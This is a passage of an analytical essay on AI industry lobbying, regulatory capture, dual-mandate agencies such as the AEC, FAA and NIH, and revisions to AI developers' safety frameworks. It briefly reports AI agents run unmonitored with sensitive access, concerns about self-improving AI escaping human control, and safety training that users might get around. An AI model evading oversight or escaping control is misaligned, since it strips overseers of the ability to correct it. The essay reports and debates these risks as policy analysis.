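The split within the industry was easier to see in the midterms. Leading the Future is a network of political groups that wants light federal regulation, and its main funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, received money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both groups' results.

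| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It did worse in competitive races. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

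White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side. But this is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because over $64 million of that sum was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. White also counts a win by Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who had written a state AI law, as a success for the AI industry's money, because the pro-regulation part of the industry had supported him.

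Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. Legislators therefore faced the trade-off in Peltzman's theory, because siding with the industry could lose them more support than its money could buy.

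Opponents of regulation still have one large advantage. A federal AI law has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. An industry that wants no law needs to block the bill at only one of these stages, and a blocked bill may leave no amended text to examine for signs of capture.

### Shutting out rivals or staying unregulated?

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI companies want regulation for selfish reasons. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks considers some worries about AI legitimate but thinks Anthropic exaggerates them. He predicts that if models need approval before release, companies will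 wait years for it and China will overtake the United States. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for federal regulation in November 2026, Sacks called that "regulatory capture" too, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly described safety rules as a "moat" that protects established companies from competition.

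Sacks's most specific objection is to a draft bill that he attributes to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks thinks that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover much smaller ones.

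The objection has some force, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of this size costs $20 million and the price halves every two years. After six years it would cost $2.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. But lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies with little revenue. If Anthropic fought such a change without giving a good safety reason, that would be real evidence for Sacks's view, whereas accepting the change would make the accusation much weaker.

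Dickinson (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects large technology companies to shape any law written specifically for their products, and would rather let courts apply the general law on fraud, contracts and injuries. This would leave lobbyists with fewer special rules to influence. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent for a company that could not pay for the disaster it caused.

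So far, the companies that ask for federal rules have not obtained them, so even if they are attempting capture, they have not succeeded. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some of the accusers also have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that complain about capture when weaker regulation would benefit them, citing Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

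More evidence supports the opposite charge, that companies lobby to stay unregulated. Experts told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally opposed any rules for general-purpose AI and that companies had tried to narrow the EU's AI Act, for example by raising the computing threshold for advanced models. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Critics can overstate this charge too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, claimed in October 2026 that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but Public First alone spent over $63 million on the other side in the midterms.

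Both charges can be true, because companies want different things, and one company may want both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them almost nothing and force competitors to catch up, but it would not make the large companies any safer.

### Was New York's RAISE Act captured?

New York's RAISE Act is a good test of capture because its text changed after companies lobbied against it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it in 2026.

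| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Safety plan | Developer must publish one | Developer must publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
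| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New oversight office | None | One within the state's financial regulator |

Carpenter and Moss would first ask what the public interest required. Supporters of the original bill can argue that a developer should not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people, one of the harms the bill defined as critical. Opponents can reply that "unreasonable" is too vague to tell companies in advance what the law allows. They could also argue that a law close to California's, which requires developers to publish safety plans but has no such ban, is cheaper to follow. The case for the original seems stronger, because courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time, but informed people can disagree.

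It is much clearer that the text moved toward what the industry wanted. The maximum fine fell by 90%. Removing the ban probably matters more, since even a $30 million fine would hardly deter a company that expected to gain $2 billion from an early release, as in the earlier example. The new office is a change in the other direction. The amendments fit poorly with the theory that large companies use safety rules to keep out rivals, because the revenue test exempts most start-ups.

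The hardest part is showing that lobbying caused the changes, because Hochul had other reasons to want them. California had enacted its own law in September 2025, and President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws shortly before Hochul acted. However, California adopted its approach only after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that several large AI companies opposed. New York may therefore have copied a compromise that the industry had already influenced.

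Leading the Future's $8 million campaign to defeat the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in a June 2026 congressional primary cannot explain the changes, because Hochul had already signed the act. However, the network existed in 2025, and politicians may have feared its money. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) notes that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future made him its main target. The attack may have helped him on balance.

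The known facts fit weak capture, in which the weakened law is still better than none, but they do not prove it. Better evidence would come from comparing the governor's successive drafts with the companies' written requests and the dates of their meetings with her staff. The case for capture would be much stronger if the ban disappeared from the draft soon after a company asked for its removal and before anyone in the governor's office proposed following California.

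## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated a dangerous technology?

An agency can favour an industry without any lobbying if the law tells it to help that industry grow. If it must also keep the industry safe, it has a dual mandate. The US agencies for nuclear power and aviation had dual mandates by law. The agency for offshore drilling had a similar conflict because it also collected the government's income from oil. The main public funder of biomedical research has helped to police the experiments it pays for. Critics blamed each arrangement for weak oversight, and the government eventually changed all four.

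### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, to encourage civilian reactors and write their safety rules. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over licensing, the government was in a hurry to develop civilian nuclear power mainly because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could destroy the new industry before it was established.

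The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex and less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be confident that it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. The commissioners approved construction three to one, but required the company to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but he worried about the delay. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

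By then utilities were ordering much larger reactors. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel would keep producing heat, and in a large reactor the molten core might break through the building meant to contain it. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would pump in more water. The AEC planned a test reactor to find out how well these systems worked, but it diverted money from that project to fast breeder reactors.

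In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, whose core is 12 feet long, so the results did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. It decided to issue interim standards for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem.

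The public hearings on those standards began in early 1972 and took 135 days, spread over a year and a half. The transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages and showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the standards were good enough. The final rule made small but important revisions, but the hearings had a much larger effect on the AEC's credibility, which they damaged.

The AEC sometimes regulated over the industry's protests. In 1971, for example, it proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. But its duty to promote nuclear power clearly affected other decisions. When members of Congress wanted it to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, it opposed their bills unless coal and oil plants faced the same limits, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive.

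President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both began work the following January, and the research agency later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics who wanted the split had compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon had also asked Congress for a separate licensing agency after the 1973 oil embargo, presumably to get reactors approved faster.

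The NRC did much the same work as the AEC's regulatory staff had done, but officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule its safety decisions. Accidents continued after the split. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that nearly disabled the safety equipment. The Three Mile Island accident followed four years later.

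### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules. So a safety rule that delayed a well also delayed income the agency was supposed to collect.

In 2008, the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026). In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), a watchdog group complained that the agency saw itself as the industry's partner. The agency had given a safety award to Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In April 2010, the rig exploded while drilling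 for BP, killing 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over the next three months.

A presidential commission investigated the blowout. Its co-chairman Bob Graham concluded that the desire for revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. He also said that the regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched". The Interior Department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* adds that the commission blamed a chronic lack of resources as well as conflicting missions. But the commission's lawyers found no evidence that ethical lapses at the agency had contributed to the blowout, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The worst of the 2008 scandal had involved an office that handled oil revenue, not the people who inspected rigs. A separate safety agency with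 the same few engineers might well have missed the same problems.

Within a month of the explosion, and without waiting for the commission, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and had to be divided, The Regulatory Review reports. By late 2011 one office collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement policed the rigs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had wanted to go further and create an independent agency to review the safety and environmental effects of drilling. Its other co-chairman, William Reilly, told a hearing that keeping revenue and safety in the same department still looked like a conflict of interest, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management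 Service raises doubts* (2010).

The separation of leasing from safety lasted about 15 years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration under one director. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection separate and keeps the existing safety regulations. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to mistakes by companies rather than to the old agency's structure, and says the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems. An association of offshore developers had welcomed the plan for similar reasons. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and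 safety.

Burgum's argument has some force. The department adopted stricter rules on well control and blowout preventers after the spill, so any improvement since then may be due more to the rules than to the split. Fifteen years without a comparable spill is weak evidence that the split worked, because spills of that size are so rare. But according to the order, the merger will also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which gives the official in charge of safety another goal to meet.

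The merger was easy because Salazar had divided the agency by departmental order, which a later secretary could reverse with another order. Reuniting the two halves of the AEC would take an act of Congress.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to keep flying safe and to encourage civil aviation. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* describes how criticism of this combination grew after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people aboard.

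Congress changed the law that autumn. One senator said the FAA could now focus "solely and deliberately" on safety. The conference report, which settled the final text, was much less ambitious. It made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and deleted some of the promotional language, but kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The negotiators wanted to address "public perceptions" that there might be a conflict, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The reform therefore changed the FAA's stated priorities but hardly affected how it worked.

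In particular, it did not affect delegation. The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it authorise private individuals and companies to do some of the checking. The FAA used to appoint these people itself. In 2005 it adopted a system that let a manufacturer choose which of its own employees would act for the FAA. Those employees still depended on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions.

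The 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down if a single sensor failed. Boeing wanted to convince regulators that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed that training. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

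The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

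This is strong evidence that delegation brought back a conflict of interest, but not that delegation alone caused the crashes. FAA engineers also did not understand how powerful the software had become, partly because Boeing had not made this clear. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was still an appropriate way to certify aircraft. Stronger wording in 1996 probably wouldn't have helped, because Boeing's authorised employees had reason to please Boeing whatever the FAA's mandate was.

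In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each employee a large manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and must give these employees advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the employees' work face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new systems. These changes gave the FAA more control over who does the checking, but the employees still work for the manufacturer. In 2024 an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation against these employees.

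### The National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) exists to advance medical research, but it has also overseen risky experiments since 1976, when it turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines. That oversight may require it to stop work that its own reviewers picked as good science. Its own scientists have also done some of the most controversial work, including research with a reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

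In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu experiments that Lipsitch has criticised. The experiments used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The board could only debate what to publish, because the NIH had already paid for the experiments and the altered viruses existed.

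Later policies moved the review earlier. A 2012 policy required extra scrutiny for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on flu and two coronaviruses. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they received money. However, the funding agency chose which proposals to send, and only a handful reached the panel.

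In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to replace the existing policy within 120 days. The replacement, the 2026 policy described earlier, came more than ten months late. It bans funding for seven categories of research. The virologist Wain-Hobson concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban now covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists.

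Lipsitch thinks the new policy could prove too loose or too strict because so much of it is vague. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports his view and a harsher one from the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to frighten researchers away from infectious diseases in general. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

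Funding agencies keep the final decision on risky projects under the 2026 policy, but the Risky Research Review Act would take it away from them. Redfield and Moffit (2026), in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, support the Act for that reason. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, with nine members and $30 million a year according to LegisTrack. According to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, the board would have binding powers to approve federally funded projects, pause them or require changes. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2025, but by mid-2026 the full Senate had not passed it and the House version was still in committee. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

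### How much did the dual mandate matter?

The case against dual mandates is strongest for the Atomic Energy Commission, where officials hid a safety result and approved a permit partly to avoid delay. At the Minerals Management Service, shortages of expertise and money may have mattered at least as much as the conflict. The FAA's most serious known conflict came from delegation. Critics of the NIH can point to poor safeguards but not to a proven disaster, since scientists still disagree about whether the Covid pandemic began in a laboratory.

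These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators study an agency's mandate after something has gone wrong, so agencies that have combined promotion and safety without trouble attract little attention. Accidents also happen under single-purpose regulators, as Three Mile Island showed. Four American cases therefore cannot show whether separation reduces the risk of an accident, or by how much.

The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on accident rates. A family living near Detroit in 1956 could not tell whether the AEC had approved the reactor because it was safe enough or because the AEC wanted it built. Hobbes's objection to an arbitrator who gains from one side's victory applies here, even though no commissioner stood to make money. After 1975, the people who licensed reactors no longer had the job of promoting them.

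Separating regulation from promotion will achieve little, however, if the new regulator has too few engineers and must rely on the developer's. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. A legislature that gives an agency a pure safety mandate without funding enough staff may simply shift the conflict of interest to the developer's engineers, as happened with the 737 MAX.

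### Did the split make nuclear regulation too cautious?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the 1974 split replaced one bias with another. If an official approves a reactor that later melts down, there will be an inquiry and public anger, but hardly anyone outside the industry will notice if the official delays a good reactor for years. Without a duty to promote nuclear power, they argue, a regulator has no reason to resist this pressure toward caution.

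Delaying a nuclear reactor can cause deaths as well as add costs. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if coal plants supplied that electricity instead, each year of delay would cause about 200 deaths. The true number could be far lower or higher, depending on the plants' filters and how many people live downwind.

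The critics' main evidence is how few reactors the country has built. According to an executive order Trump signed in May 2025, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the originally estimated cost.

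But the dates don't fit the critics' explanation well. The NRC issued some of those 133 permits in its first four years. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, when the NRC had just opened and could not yet have deterred them. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the oil embargo, borrowing had become expensive, and utilities were cancelling coal plants too. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power had not kept licensing quick either. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", and the average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970.

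Regulation probably did more to raise the cost of plants already under construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to half-built reactors, when changes are expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Critics can fairly reply that some of the extra supervision was itself a response to regulation.

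France's record gives the critics some support. Its nuclear inspectors belonged to the industry ministry when it built most of its reactors, and it connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999 without a major accident. But France also had a single state-owned utility that built a few standard designs repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot separate the effect of the regulator from that of the building programme.

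A duty to promote an industry may also be an unreliable protection against excessive caution, and it is not the only one. The NIH exists to advance research, yet it suspended work on tuberculosis when the president demanded action on dangerous experiments. It might be better to require a regulator to weigh a technology's public benefits without making it responsible for the industry's growth. In the earlier example of a product release, the 2% limit on risk already reflected the benefits to customers and patients, so a regulator could apply it without considering whether the company prospered.

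Congress took a step in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society. The act left promotion to the Department of Energy. The change will be hard to assess because the White House has directly pressured the NRC since 2025 to approve reactors faster.

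## Have the rules that AI developers wrote for themselves held?

Congress has not yet passed a law that limits the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. So since 2023, many of the limits have come from the developers, in documents called safety frameworks. A developer can fail to keep its own rule by breaking it or by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, which published the first framework, has admitted a few small breaches, but its revisions to the framework have mattered much more.

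### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have and states which protections it will adopt if a model acquires them. One such ability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was significantly helping people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a capability threshold and dealt with it in four steps:

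1. Staff ran quick tests to see whether a new model was much more capable than the last one they had examined thoroughly. Six months of accumulated improvements also triggered a full examination.
2. In the full examination, they tested the model without its safety training, because a thief or a clever user might get around that training.
3. If they could not show that the model was well below the threshold, Anthropic treated it as having crossed it.
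4. The model then needed "AI Safety Level 3" protection: safeguards against persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would stop most criminals from stealing it. If Anthropic could provide neither these nor an adequate substitute, it had to withdraw or delete the model.

The third step is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. But the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on both the threshold and the protections. The officer also interpreted the policy where it was unclear. Anthropic therefore set the acceptable risk, wrote the standard, checked its own compliance and settled disputes. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, learned of a decision before the release, but the policy did not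 require their approval.

### Three years of revisions

The first version of Anthropic's policy was the strictest about pausing. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. A footnote ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

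| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause; tests at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months; staff argue that a model is safe instead of relying on tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
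| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; regular public reports on risk |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research redefined twice; trustees approve outside reviewers; fewer staff see the full reports |

Anthropic keeps a public log of these changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it reported four lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then doubled the interval between tests because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but a company usually can't loosen a rule it has broken if someone else sets the rule.

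Other changes came shortly before a rule would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its level 4 measures before any model reached level 3. It dropped that deadline in March 2025, and two months later it placed its first models under level 3 protection. That same month, it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly did not depend on such a theft.

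The threshold for automated AI research has moved most often. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it adopted a different threshold, the ability to achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

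A company that changes its rules is not necessarily acting in bad faith. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for chatbots, and by 2026 its models could use computers and carry out long tasks without supervision. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because a model was about to cross it.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

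Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

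Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. If one of them pauses, the total falls from 4% to 3% at best, and it may not fall at all if customers move to a less careful rival. All four can decide against pausing for this reason, which leaves the risk at 4%. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company another reason to loosen its commitments. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic had rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse in order to avoid such a race.

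Anthropic gave more reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels may be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable governments' top-priority operations. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by then, but they had moved slowly. It could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

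Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have made them safe, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither condition is likely to hold while several companies compete closely and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

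The rewrite also added some useful constraints. The board and the trustees must now approve the report supporting any decision that Anthropic justifies largely by pointing to the risks other developers create. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the August report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had let AI agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It would probably have left that out if it wanted only good publicity.

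In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that people misread the old policy as an unbreakable commitment. He points out that the company could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the exception in the 2023 text was narrower. It concerned an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have loosened its rules only after consulting governments.

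### What the critics say

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard. It quotes the company's chief scientist, who no longer saw the sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the policy's scope as well. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products, such as chatbot errors. The biologists at Asilomar also chose which dangers their rules would cover, and left out weapons.

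The most prominent criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

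The statement is partly unfair. It says Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, but the company announced the February rewrite, explained it at length and kept the old versions online. Some signatories run or helped found other AI companies. The signatories also disagree about the remedy, with some wanting AI development to slow down and others wanting it to speed up.

The signatories have a conflict of interest whatever their motives. Mint reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. The threshold for automated AI research is supposed to mark the point at which that process becomes dangerous. The company's managers therefore have a financial reason to set the threshold high, even if they want to set it correctly. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon,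 a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, thinks both companies care more about beating rivals than about safety.

### Other developers and the evidence on kept promises

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. Both made their promises conditional on competitors' behavior, and they did so before Anthropic. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little good if others did not adopt them. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections, though it would first have to announce the change and judge that the overall risk would not rise much.

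The most direct study of whether companies kept their promises covers an earlier set of pledges, made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only about half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. Companies also lost points for work they did without publishing evidence, so some may have kept more promises than their scores suggest, but the public cannot check that work or rely on it.

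The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their current practice, not on whether they kept their promises. Reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The institute, which Tegmark chairs, is not a neutral grader because it campaigns for tighter control of AI. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, and that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone.

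### California's law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards and security against theft, but the developer decides where the thresholds lie and which safeguards are good enough.

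Under California law, a court can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This partly answers Hobbes's complaint about promises that nobody enforces. But the developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so it can release itself from the obligation. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a developer can't be fined for breaking a commitment it didn't make. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

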